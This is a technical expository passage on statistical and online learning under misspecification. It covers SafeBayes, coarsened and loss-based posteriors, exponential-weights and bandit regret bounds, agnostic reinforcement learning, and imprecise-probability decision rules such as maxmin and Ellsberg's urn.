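A smaller η reduces how much a mixture can gain by outperforming its members. Below a critical value, the gain is too small to matter, and the posterior concentrates near the best hypothesis. A smaller η also slows learning, because it gives the prior more weight. The critical value depends on the unknown truth, so the learner has to estimate a suitable η from the data.

The obvious Bayesian method is to choose the η that gives the data the highest probability. It fails here, because that criterion is the mixture's log loss, which hypercompression makes look good. Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm of 2012 changes the score. For each η, it goes through the data in order and adds up the log loss that the learner would expect if it drew a single hypothesis from its current posterior and predicted with that hypothesis alone. It then selects the η that minimises

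Σᵢ E[−ln p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)], with θ drawn from the tempered posterior based on the first i − 1 points.

The mixture's own log loss averages the hypotheses' probabilities before taking the logarithm. With equal weights on heads-probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, for example, the mixture loses 0.693 nats on every toss, but a hypothesis drawn at random loses 0.752 on average. The gap vanishes if the posterior concentrates on hypotheses that make the same predictions. To get a low SafeBayes score, a posterior must therefore put its weight on hypotheses that predict well individually.

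In the experiment with the zero points, SafeBayes soon found the right four covariates. It needed about twice as many observations as in the control experiment to reach the same squared error, which is reasonable when half the points carry almost no information. In the control experiment, it did slightly worse than standard Bayes. In a related simulation with polynomials and 100 data points, SafeBayes chose η ≈ 0.4. Grünwald and van Ommen also tried cross-validation, which scores models on held-out data. It had severe problems too when they used it to choose the number of covariates. It worked well for choosing η when they scored by squared error, but not when they scored by log loss.

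The 2012 convergence theorem needs several conditions:

- The data are independent draws from one distribution.
- No hypothesis gives any outcome more than some fixed multiple of the probability that another hypothesis gives it.
- The prior puts enough weight near the nearest hypothesis.
- The learner uses the average of its posteriors at all sample sizes so far, instead of the latest one.

If these hold, the averaged posterior concentrates on hypotheses whose relative entropy from the truth is as low as the class allows. Linear regression with bell-curve noise violates the second condition, so the theorem does not cover the experiment used to argue for SafeBayes. Later work by Grünwald and Mehta proved convergence rates for tempered posteriors without that condition, but did not prove that SafeBayes finds the right η. In the *Supplementary material* to the journal version, Grünwald and van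 Ommen say that relying on it to do so "requires a leap of faith". They also list as a practical drawback that the chosen η depends on the order of the data, even when that order is meaningless.

SafeBayes also takes more computation, because it needs a new posterior for each candidate value of η at each data point. The main experiment used 25 values, from 1 down to 1/256, so 100 observations require 2,500 posteriors. Linear regression has a formula for each posterior, but many other models need a long simulation for each one.

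SafeBayes does not help the learner with two wrong coins. Either hypothesis loses 0.752 nats on average per toss of a fair coin, so every η has the same expected score and the choice of η is left to chance. Grünwald and van Ommen offer a diagnostic for this case, the running total of the gap between the two kinds of loss. For a fair coin and the hypotheses 0.2 and 0.8, they argue that the total grows roughly like the square root of the number of tosses. If one of the hypotheses were true, it should grow far more slowly. The learner can thus discover that its class is wrong, but the diagnostic does not provide a better hypothesis.

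### Coarsened posteriors

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, assume that the recorded data are a slightly corrupted copy of ideal data that follow one of the hypotheses. They condition on the ideal data being close to the recorded data, whereas ordinary Bayesian inference conditions on the two being identical. Close means that the relative entropy between the frequencies in the two datasets is below a threshold R. Since the size of the corruption is unknown, they give R an exponential distribution with mean 1/α.

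The exact calculation is hard, but tempering approximates it, with a power that falls as the number of observations n grows:

η = 1/(1 + n/α).

The data then count as nη observations, a number that rises with n but never exceeds α. In the limit, the weight of hypothesis θ is proportional to

π(θ) × e^(−α D(q‖p_θ)),

where q is the true distribution of an observation. Nearer hypotheses get more weight, but the posterior never concentrates on one of them. Miller and Dunson prove this limit for data that behave like independent draws from q, given a consistent estimate of the relative entropy. Their small-sample formula for η has a solid derivation only when the number of possible outcomes is finite.

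They illustrate the method with scientists who want to know whether a coin is fair and think that recording errors could shift the share of heads by about 0.02, which corresponds to α = 1,250. If 51 per cent of the tosses land heads, the standard posterior probability that the coin is fair falls to about one in two million after 100,000 tosses, while the coarsened posterior levels off at about 0.96. If 56 per cent land heads, which is more than recording errors could explain, the coarsened posterior drops to about 0.003.

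Coarsening repairs the two-coin example. With α = 100, a surplus of 10 heads in 100 tosses gives odds of 32 to 1, but a surplus of 100 in 10,000 tosses gives odds of only 2 to 1. As the tosses continue, the odds tend to 1 to 1 because both coins are equally far from the truth. The learner's forecast probability of heads therefore approaches one half, which is correct.

The insurance example is harder. With equal prior weights, A's odds over B in the limit are e^(0.215α), and the learner buys the insurance only if those odds are below 1.25. So α must be at most about 1, which means that all the data together count for no more than about one observation. Coarsening leaves several hypotheses with non-negligible posterior weight, but it still ranks them by relative entropy, regardless of the stakes.

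In a more practical example, Miller and Dunson drew data from two skewed clusters and fitted a model in which every cluster is a symmetric bell curve. As the sample grew to 10,000, the standard posterior kept adding clusters to fit the skew, while the coarsened posterior settled on two. They say the method's main disadvantage is that it can leave the posterior too spread out, for instance when the model is less wrong than the modeller expected.

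For a given α, the computation usually takes no longer than ordinary Bayes, and sampling algorithms often run faster on the flattened likelihood. Choosing α takes more computation. Li, Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, object that the usual heuristic requires dozens of complete sampling runs. They add that coarsening has no formal guarantee of choosing the right model and failed in some simple cases in their experiments. The tempering shortcut also depends on using relative entropy. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) instead uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The coarsened likelihood is then hard to maximise directly, so the paper approximates the maximum by weighting the data points unequally.

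### Updating on a loss

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, drop the requirement that θ stand for a probability model. It can be any quantity that a loss function ℓ(θ, x) connects to the data. For a median, the loss could be the distance |θ − x|. The update is

π(θ | x) ∝ π(θ) × e^(−w ℓ(θ, x)),

where w > 0 sets the weight of the data against the prior. If the loss is log loss and w is 1, this is Bayes' rule.

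They derive the formula from a decision problem. The learner chooses a new distribution over θ by minimising the sum of two penalties, one for expected loss on the data and one for departing from the prior. They also require coherence, meaning that two observations must lead to the same beliefs whether the learner processes them together or one at a time. Coherence forces the second penalty to be relative entropy, and the exponential formula follows. Under suitable conditions, the posterior concentrates on the θ with the lowest expected loss under the true distribution, whatever that distribution is.

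This can fix the insurance decision. Let θ be one of two policies, always buying or always declining, and let the loss be the money spent or lost. Buying costs 5 a round and declining costs 10 on average, so the weight eventually moves to buying, although the learner has no model of the three outcomes. This can take many rounds because disasters are rare. After 400 rounds, the expected difference in total cost is 2,000 and its standard deviation is about the same, so a lucky run can still make declining look better. After 10,000 rounds, the expected difference is about five standard deviations.

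The modeller now has to choose the loss, and a posterior built for one loss may be poor for another. Grünwald and van Ommen note that the best predictor is a mean under squared error and a median under absolute error. They know of no general way to make one posterior concentrate on both when the two differ.

She also has to choose w. If she switches from pounds to pence, every loss grows a hundredfold, and the posterior changes unless she divides w by 100. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) stresses that w must be calibrated against the prior if the posterior is still to be read as betting odds. Bissiri and colleagues suggest several ways to set w, without recommending one over the others. One is to match the expected loss from one observation to the expected loss from the prior. For squared error around a mean, with a bell-curve prior and data of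 variance σ², this gives w = 1/(2σ²), the value in the ordinary bell-curve likelihood.

### Recent work on the learning rate

More than a decade later, statisticians still have no agreed way to choose η or w. *Generalized Bayesian Inference for Dynamic Random Dot Product Graphs* (2025), which models networks that change over time, calls the choice a barrier to adopting these methods. It treats the learning rate as an unknown and gives it a prior, as Bissiri and colleagues had also suggested. In that model the learning rate acts as the precision of Gaussian noise. This approach may be risky, because fitting η in a Bayesian way failed in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression experiment.

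*Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) shows how much the choice can matter. It reports Brier scores (the squared error of probability forecasts, so lower is better) on ten test sets. The best score came at a learning rate of 0.6 or lower in every case, but the best value varied. Three of the test sets show the pattern:

| Learning rate | Bank, split 5 | Mouse | Bug |
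|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.189 | 0.0474 | 0.300 |
| 0.4 | 0.168 | 0.0348 | 0.265 |
| 0.3 | 0.162 | 0.0335 | 0.330 |
| 0.2 | 0.158 | 0.0337 | 0.424 |
| 0.1 | 0.152 | 0.0393 | collapsed |

On the "bug" data, results are better than standard Bayes at η = 0.4 but worse at η = 0.3, so a modeller cannot assume that a very small η is safe.

*Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) proposes another criterion for choosing η. It builds on a 2019 rule that matches Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data determine a parameter, and on a 2024 method that fits the generalised posterior to one obtained by randomly reweighting the data. Such methods are designed to give the posterior the right spread, whereas SafeBayes is designed to give good predictions, so there is no reason to expect them to give the same η.

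### When the learner's actions change the data

These guarantees concern a data source that the learner's actions don't change. Grünwald and van Ommen assume independent draws from one distribution and call other cases "potentially trickier", because the log-loss bound they rely on may not be available. Miller and Dunson extend coarsening to time series, but data can form a time series without depending on the learner's actions.

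When a learner acts, each action a has its own distribution of outcomes, q_a, and the nearest hypothesis depends on which actions the learner takes. For example, the monopolist who kept switching between two prices had a different best-fitting demand line at each price. A theorem that the posterior concentrates on the nearest hypothesis then doesn't pick out a single hypothesis.

None of these methods can correct the overconfident worker's belief about his ability, which he overrated before settling at too low an effort. His prior gives every other ability a weight of zero, and no change to the likelihood can raise that weight. Tempering multiplies all his evidence by the same factor, so he approaches the same effort more slowly. SafeBayes would lower η little, if at all, because his model fits the data he generates. Coarsening would leave him permanently unsure about the rate of return on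 his effort, but still certain of his ability.

Loss-based updating requires the loss that each option would have incurred. The insurance learner has this information if it sees the disasters whether or not it is insured, but a learner that chooses between two actions and sees only the reward of the one it takes lacks it. A lower learning rate may keep such a learner trying both actions for longer, but none of these theorems guarantees that it will settle on the better one.

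## What can be guaranteed by competing with a fixed set of predictors or policies?

A learner can drop every assumption about how its data are produced if it aims only to do nearly as well as whichever member of a comparison class turns out best. Even an adversary may choose the data. Learning theorists call this approach agnostic. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best member in hindsight.

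The Bayesian mixture already keeps this regret low for log loss. For other losses, the standard method is exponential weights, or Hedge, which *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) credits to Vovk (1990) and to Littlestone and Warmuth (1994).

### Exponential weights

Suppose the comparison class has N members, usually called experts. In each round the learner picks one expert at random and follows its advice. It then sees what every expert lost in that round, a number between 0 and 1. If Lᵢ is the total loss of expert i so far, the learner picks expert i with probability proportional to

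e^(−ηLᵢ),

where η > 0 is the learning rate. This is the same formula as Bissiri and colleagues' loss-based update, but here it comes with a guarantee for every sequence of losses.

The random choice is essential. Suppose one expert always predicts heads and the other always predicts tails. If the learner is deterministic, an adversary can work out its next prediction and make it wrong in every round, while one of the two experts is right at least half the time. If the learner randomises, the guarantee holds even against an adversary who knows the algorithm and all past choices, as long as the adversary fixes the losses before the learner's next random draw. It does not cover a predictor like Gelb's Omega if that predictor can foresee the draw.

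The proof tracks W, the sum of all the weights e^(−ηLᵢ), which starts at N. If the learner's expected loss in a round is ℓ, a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma shows that the round multiplies W by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). After T rounds with a total expected loss of L, W is therefore at most N e^(−ηL + η²T/8). But W is also at least the weight of the best expert, e^(−ηL*), where L* is that expert's total loss. Taking logarithms gives

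L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

A small η makes the learner slow to leave bad experts, and a large η makes it overreact to single rounds. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives a regret of at most

√(T ln N / 2).

*Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (2012) uses the same argument for experts that may not predict in every round. With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.061 and the regret is at most about 152, or 0.015 per round. With a million experts, the regret is at most 263.

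This protects the learner with two wrong coins, who lost about 960 on average over 10,000 tosses by buying overpriced tickets on the leading face. Let one expert always buy those tickets and the other never buy. A ticket that costs 0.6 either gains 0.4 or loses 0.6, so the outcomes span an interval of length one, which is all the proof requires. Never buying loses nothing, so the learner's expected total loss is at most 59, however the coin lands.

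The insurance example is harder because a disaster costs 1,000 and the regret bound grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. With two policies, always buying and always declining, the bound after 10,000 rounds is about 58,900. Buying saves only 50,000 on average, so the guarantee doesn't rule out doing as badly as always declining. After a million rounds, the bound is 589,000 and the average saving is 5 million. A learner that tunes η to the best expert's total loss instead of T has a bound of about 9,000 after 10,000 rounds, because that loss is small compared with the worst case. *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (Gerchinovitz, 2016) calls bounds of this kind first-order.

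### Infinitely many experts

The proof also works for countably many experts if their starting weights sum to one. W then starts at 1, and the regret against an expert with starting weight w is at most

ln(1/w)/η + ηT/8.

The starting weights can favour simple experts, as the universal prior does. An expert with a 100-bit program and a starting weight of w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ has ln(1/w) ≈ 69.3. If the learner tunes η for this expert, its regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 589. Unlike the bound for log loss, this bound grows with √T.

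The learner does not know in advance which expert to tune η for. If it sets η = √(8/T), its bound against the same expert rises to 2,486. *Prediction strategies without loss* (2010) proves a regret bound of order √(T × program length), holding simultaneously against all programs that run within a time limit, but its algorithm takes time exponential in the sequence length.

The diagonal argument against computable versions of Solomonoff's predictor also rules out a computable learner that competes with every computable predictor. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) therefore restricts the comparison class to primitive-recursive forecasters, which are programs where every loop has a limit on its repetitions set before it starts. Such programs always halt, and a computer can list them all. Leshem gives forecaster e a starting weight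 w = 1/((e+1)(e+2)) and adds forecasters gradually. The millionth has a weight of about 10⁻¹², so ln(1/w) is only 27.6. *Computable universal online learning* (2025) also adds experts gradually, restarting exponential weights in blocks of doubling length with one more expert each time.

Leshem's predictor is computable, and its regret against each forecaster in the class grows more slowly than T. But Leshem proves that no primitive-recursive predictor could achieve this, so the learner still has to be more powerful than the forecasters it competes with. Leshem concedes that primitive-recursive programs may have astronomical running times, but the construction also works for narrower classes, such as predictors with a polynomial time limit.

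### Large classes are hard to search

The regret bound depends on the logarithm of the number of experts, but the plain algorithm has to update every expert's weight in every round. Halfspaces, for example, classify an input by checking whether a weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold. With 100 yes-no features there are at most 2^10,000 halfspaces, so ln N is at most 6,931. After a million examples, the regret of exponential weights is below 0.06 per example, but no computer could store a weight for every halfspace.

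A cleverer algorithm probably cannot avoid this problem in general. If some halfspace classifies every example correctly, linear programming finds one efficiently. But *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (Daniely, 2015) shows that, under a certain hardness assumption, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee an error rate noticeably below 50 per cent when the best halfspace makes a few mistakes, say on 1 per cent of examples. This holds even if the learner may output a classifier of any form. An efficient online algorithm with low regret would give a learner with such a guarantee, so the same assumption rules out that algorithm too.

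The assumption concerns systems of equations that each state whether the sum of certain unknown bits is odd or even. If all the equations can hold at once, Gaussian elimination solves the system. Daniely assumes that no efficient algorithm can tell a random system from one in which almost all the equations can hold at once. Nobody has proved this, though several large families of algorithms provably fail at the task. The hardness result also concerns the worst-case distribution of inputs. If the inputs are uniformly distributed, efficient algorithms can come close to the best halfspace.

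### Seeing only the chosen action's loss

So far the learner has seen every expert's loss. In a bandit problem, it chooses one of A actions and sees only that action's loss. The Exp3 algorithm handles this by estimating the missing losses. If the learner chose an action with probability p and lost ℓ, Exp3 records a loss of ℓ/p for that action and 0 for all the others. For example, suppose an action has a loss of 0.5 and the learner chooses it with probability 0.1. Its recorded loss is 5 when chosen and 0 otherwise, which is 0.5 on average. Exp3 then applies exponential weights to the recorded losses.

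These estimates are correct on average but noisy, especially for actions that the learner rarely chooses. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) proves a bound of

√(2TA ln A)

on the gap between the learner's expected loss and the lowest expected loss of any single action. Over 10,000 rounds, this is about 679 for 10 actions and 3,035 for 100 actions. The latter is 20 times the bound for a learner that sees all 100 losses.

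Regret cannot be reduced much further. Gerchinovitz cites a 1995 result by Auer and colleagues that for every bandit learner some adversary forces a regret of order √(TA). Adversarial losses add little difficulty, though. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) notes that the bound for them is slightly better than the one it proves for losses drawn independently from fixed distributions. EXP3 can also run quickly, since *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) describes versions whose expected running time per round does not grow with the number of actions.

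If the learner sees information before it acts, such as a patient's medical history, the experts can be policies that map this information to actions. According to *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015), an extension called Exp4 has regret of order √(TA ln N), up to logarithmic factors, against N such policies. The regret thus grows only slowly with the number of policies, provided each decision affects only the current round.

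### Worlds that react to the learner

Comparing a learner with the best fixed action in hindsight can mislead if the learner's choices influence what happens later. Suppose a learner plays 1,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the learner's last move. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. A learner that always defects earns 1,004 in total. No fixed action would have earned more against the moves that tit-for-tat actually made, so the learner's regret is zero. But a learner that always cooperated would have earned 3,000, because tit-for-tat would have cooperated in every round.

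One could instead compare the learner's total reward with what each policy would have earned if the learner had followed it from the start. Against some adversaries, no learner can do well by this standard. For example, an adversary could let the first action determine all later rewards, and the learner has to choose that action without knowing which one is better.

*Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* proposes a partial remedy, in which the learner gives control to one expert at a time for longer and longer periods, so that an expert that cooperates with tit-for-tat has time to show good results. The algorithm remains computable even when the experts are all programs on a universal machine. Its average regret after t steps shrinks like t^(−1/10), or nearly t^(−1/3) with improvements. At the slower rate, cutting the average regret to a tenth takes ten billion times as many steps. An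 irreversible mistake by one expert also continues to affect the learner after another expert takes control.

Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because actions affect the next state of the world as well as the reward. The learner acts in episodes of H steps, and at each step it observes the current state and chooses an action. A policy specifies what to do in every state.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, consider a learner whose opponent also influences the rewards and the next state. The learner does not see the opponent's actions. They prove that the regret against the best policy in hindsight over T episodes can be at least of order

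min{√(2^H × T), T}.

Until the number of episodes reaches the order of 2^H, the regret grows linearly. With 30 steps per episode, 2^H is about a billion.

The proof uses a combination lock whose combination is a string of H secret bits that stays the same in every episode. Each step has two possible states, one on the winning path and one on the losing path. The right action depends on the state and on one secret bit, and a single wrong action puts the learner on the losing path for the rest of the episode. In each episode the opponent randomly chooses which state at each step is on the winning path, so the learner cannot tell from the states whether its actions were right. It can tell only from the final reward, and it has to guess all H bits to earn the high reward. This is as hard as a bandit problem with 2^H actions, even though one fixed policy, which uses the right bits, wins in every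 episode.

A learner that sees the opponent's moves can still fail if the comparison class is too rich. In an example from *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022), the opponent tosses a fair coin at each of H steps, and the learner earns 1 if it matches the last toss. Every learner averages one half per episode. But if a policy may depend on earlier tosses, the best one in hindsight can use the first H − 1 tosses to identify an episode and match its last toss, even though the earlier tosses don't help predict the last one. The regret over T episodes is therefore at least T/4 unless T is at least 2^(H−2).

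Learning is feasible if the adversary controls only the rewards and the rules for moving between states stay fixed. Tian and colleagues cite an algorithm for this case whose regret grows with √T and only polynomially with H. *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making* explains more generally why changing rules make learning harder. The difficulty depends on the convex hull of the model class, which is the set of all mixtures of its models. In the lock example, the opponent's random choice mixes many locks, and the mixture hides information that a single fixed lock would reveal. Regret can also be measured against a weaker benchmark, the reward that the learner could guarantee itself against any opponent. For this benchmark, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) obtain regret of order √T in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*.

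### Agnostic learning in a fixed environment

Agnostic reinforcement learning can be infeasible even without an opponent. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) considers a fixed but unknown environment and a class of policies that may not contain the optimal one. The learner must find a policy whose expected reward is within ε of that of the best policy in the class.

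In ordinary classification, each labelled example can be used to test every classifier, so for a finite class the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of classifiers. An episode of reinforcement learning can directly test only the policies that would have taken the same actions. In the worst case, the number of samples needed is therefore proportional to the number of possible action sequences (A^H), the number of policies in the class or the number of state-action pairs, whichever is smallest.

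Some large classes are much easier. Jia and colleagues define the spanning capacity of a policy class as the largest number of state-action pairs that its policies can reach at a single step in any deterministic environment. Suppose each policy takes action 1 in one particular state and action 0 everywhere else. There may be millions of such policies, but each can leave the path produced by always taking action 0 only once, so the spanning capacity is H + 1.

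If the learner has a simulator that it can start in any state, it needs a number of samples proportional to the spanning capacity, up to factors of H and the logarithm of the number of policies. A learner that can only play ordinary episodes may need far more. Jia and colleagues construct an environment with so many combination locks that such a learner almost never sees the same one twice, whereas a learner with a simulator could return to a lock and try again.

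They also identify a structure, called the sunflower property, that makes a polynomial number of ordinary episodes sufficient when the spanning capacity is also small. A class with this property has a small core of policies, and every policy in the class behaves like some core policy until it passes through one of a few special states. The learner can then use episodes from the core policies to evaluate the whole class and treat the special states separately. The bound on the number of episodes contains the sixth power of the number of special states, so ten of them contribute a factor of a million. Neither condition is enough alone, and no one has found a single condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

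Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, asks whether other kinds of help would make the problem easier. One is an expert who can tell the learner the value of any action in any state. If the expert's own policy is in the class, the spanning capacity no longer matters. Otherwise, the number of samples can still grow at least linearly with the spanning capacity. Li proves that starting episodes from a varied selection of states does not make agnostic learning efficient in general. It does work in "block" environments if the learner can also return to any state already seen. In these environments, a few hidden states produce many different observations, and each observation can come from only one hidden state.

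*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) shows that realizability alone is not enough for learning from few samples, so theorists make further structural assumptions even when it holds.

### Paying for the distance to the truth

Another common way to relax realizability is to keep a class of models and let the guarantee weaken as the models get worse. If ε is the distance between the environment and the nearest model in the class, a typical bound has the form

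regret ≤ C√T + cεT,

where C and c depend on the class and the algorithm. Suppose both constants are 1 and ε is 0.01. After 10,000 rounds, each term is 100. After a million rounds, the first term is 1,000 and the second is 10,000. The guaranteed average shortfall never drops below 0.01 per round, which may be perfectly acceptable if the models are good.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, object that these bounds typically require a model to be accurate uniformly over all states, whereas realistic approximations are often inaccurate outside particular regions. Suppose a model is accurate to within 0.01 in 99 per cent of states and wrong by 0.5 in the rest. Its uniform error is 0.5, so the bound allows a loss of 0.5 per round, even if a good policy would never enter the bad states. Counting errors only in the states the learner visits would give a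 smaller figure, but those states depend on the policy it is still trying to find.

Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probability distributions can describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but not the behaviour of the people around it, who may also react to what it did earlier. With a uniform error measure, the predictions about people would determine the whole model's error. Treating the environment as an adversary does not solve this either because, as Appel and Kosoy point out, even feasible adversarial learning requires the environment to have a simple description within each round. In adversarial linear bandits, for instance, the reward function may change each round but must always be linear in the action.

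## How can belief be a set of probabilities, and how does one act on it?

A household robot that cannot predict what the people around it will do can still represent the little it knows about them with a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in the 1970s that a person's beliefs can take this form even if she has examined her own opinions perfectly. The statistician Peter Walley built a theory of inference on this idea in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*.

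### Buying and selling prices

Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of modern Bayesian theory, identified a person's probability for an event with her fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. He assumed that if she won't buy the ticket at some price, she must be happy to sell it at that price. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* on imprecise probabilities, C.A.B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961, and Walley's theory drops it. A person then has two prices for a gamble X. Her lower expectation is the highest price at which she would buy X, and her upper expectation is the lowest price at which she would sell it. If her credal set is C, these are

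lower expectation of X = min E_p(X), upper expectation of X = max E_p(X), over all p in C.

The lower expectation is thus the same as the worst-case expectation. If the probability of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.45, she buys a heads ticket for at most 0.3 and sells one for at least 0.45. At a price of 0.4 she does neither. A Bayesian with a single probability cannot abstain like this, because whenever buying has a negative expected value, selling has a positive one.

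Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, gives three conditions that make a set of buying prices coherent:

- No gamble's price is below its worst possible payoff.
- Multiplying the stakes by a positive number multiplies the price by the same number.
- The price of two gambles together is at least the sum of their separate prices.

De Finetti's fair price for several gambles together always equals the sum of their separate fair prices, but buying prices can sum to less. In the coin example, the buying prices for a heads ticket and a tails ticket are 0.3 and 0.55, which sum to 0.85, although the two tickets together always pay 1. Exactly one closed convex set of distributions produces a person's coherent buying prices for all gambles, so the prices and the credal set contain the same information.

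Prices for events alone give less information than prices for all gambles. In an example of Walley's, someone judges that a football team is no more likely to win than not, at least as likely to win as to draw, and at least as likely to draw as to lose. These judgements imply that the probability of a win is between 1/3 and 1/2, of a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and of a loss between 0 and 1/3. But the intervals allow a win to have probability 1/3 and a draw 1/2, which contradicts the second judgement. The lower expectation of a gamble that gains 1 on a win and loses 1 on a draw is therefore 0 under the original judgements but −1/6 under the intervals alone.

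Requiring the set to be convex can add distributions that contradict something all the experts agree on. Suppose two experts agree that events X and Y are independent, but one gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. If a person includes both experts' distributions in her credal set, convexity forces her to include their average. The average gives each event a probability of 1/2, so independence would require "X and Y" to have a probability of 1/4, but the average gives it 5/18.

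### Ellsberg's urn

An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and a bettor chooses first between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV:

| Bet | Wins $100 if the ball is | Lowest probability of winning | Highest probability of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II | black | 0 | 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
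| IV | black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. If they were maximising expected value with a single prior, preferring I to II would mean that red is more probable than black. Preferring IV to III would mean that black or yellow is more probable than red or yellow, and therefore that black is more probable than red. No prior satisfies both conditions. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, nevertheless considered such behaviour "deliberate and orderly" and thought a simple decision rule could describe it.

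Maximin is one such rule. Let the credal set contain every distribution in which red has probability 1/3. In the worst case, bet I is then worth $33.33 and bet II is worth nothing, because there may be no black balls. Bet IV is worth $66.67 in the worst case and bet III only $33.33, because there may be no yellow ones. The worst case changes from one bet to another, so no single prior can reproduce these choices. Economists call this kind of uncertainty, to which the agent assigns no probabilities, Knightian, after Frank Knight.

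The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the pattern as robust in many experiments, though some studies find it rarer than people usually think. It also reports Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein's rival explanation that people may rely on habits that assume someone can manipulate the odds, since in ordinary life anyone who offers a bet may have an advantage. A precise Bayesian who suspects manipulation could make the same choices. A fixed single prior over the urn's contents therefore cannot explain the choices, but they don't prove that people have credal sets.

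### The maxmin theorem

When do a person's preferences fit the maximin rule? Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, answered this for choices among acts, where an act specifies a prize, or a lottery over prizes, for every state of the world. A mixture of two acts uses a lottery with known odds to decide which act's prize the person receives. Their main conditions are:

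- She can compare any two acts, and her preferences are transitive and continuous.
- If one act gives at least as good a result as another in every state, she likes it at least as much.
- She prefers f to g exactly when she prefers a mixture of f and a constant act to the same mixture of g and that constant act (certainty independence).
- If she is indifferent between f and g, she likes a mixture of them at least as much as either (uncertainty aversion).

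These conditions hold if and only if there are a utility function u and a closed convex set C of priors such that she likes f at least as much as g exactly when

min E_p[u(f)] ≥ min E_p[u(g)], with each minimum taken over all p in C.

Unless she is indifferent among all acts, her preferences determine C uniquely.

The usual Bayesian axiom is stronger than certainty independence because it requires the ranking of two acts to stay the same when both are mixed with any third act, not just a constant one. Ellsberg's bettors violate it. They prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but when each is mixed equally with a bet on yellow, they prefer the mixture with black. The red and yellow mixture gives half a chance of winning bet III, and the black and yellow mixture gives half a chance of winning bet IV. Yellow is a hedge for black because the two colours always total 60 balls. A constant prize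 doesn't hedge either bet, so mixing it in leaves the ranking unchanged.

Uncertainty aversion means she never dislikes a hedge. A bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth nothing in the worst case, but an equal mixture of them is worth $33.33 whatever the proportion of black to yellow.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's proof needs acts whose prizes can be lotteries. Ozdenoren and co-authors later derived the same rule for acts that lead directly to ordinary outcomes. In both versions, C is the set that accounts for the person's choices. C need not contain the true distribution, and the theorem doesn't explain how she should have arrived at C.

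### Leaving several options open

The condition that she can compare any two acts is controversial. Suppose the probability of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and she has no preference between a heads ticket and a sure payment of 0.5. If she were indifferent, adding 0.01 to the payment would make her prefer it. But she may well remain undecided, because some distributions in her set still favour the ticket and others the payment. Levi and Walley allow for such indecision, and their rules only divide the options into permitted and forbidden.

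Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits an option if at least one distribution in the credal set makes it the best available option. Walley's rule, maximality, permits an option unless some single alternative is better under every distribution in the set. Every E-admissible option is maximal, but some maximal options are not E-admissible.

Suppose again that a coin's probability of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.45, and that an agent must choose between a heads ticket, a tails ticket and a sure payment of 0.6. Maximin selects the payment. The other two rules permit both the payment and the tails ticket, which is worth up to 0.7, but forbid the heads ticket.

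If the interval is 0.3 to 0.7 and the payment is 0.4, the rules differ more sharply. Each ticket is worth only 0.3 in the worst case, so maximin selects the payment. E-admissibility forbids it, because under every distribution at least one ticket is worth 0.5 or more. Maximality permits it, because neither ticket is better than the payment under every distribution. A critic of maximin can object that the agent takes a payment that is not the best option under any distribution in its credal set. A defender can reply that the agent does not know which ticket is better.

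Levi suggested that an agent choose among the permitted options on other grounds, such as security against bad outcomes. But permissive rules can lead to poor choices when decisions come in sequence. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined a person with no idea how likely a coin is to land heads. She will be offered bet A, which loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and then bet B, which wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5, but if she judges each bet separately, she may refuse both.

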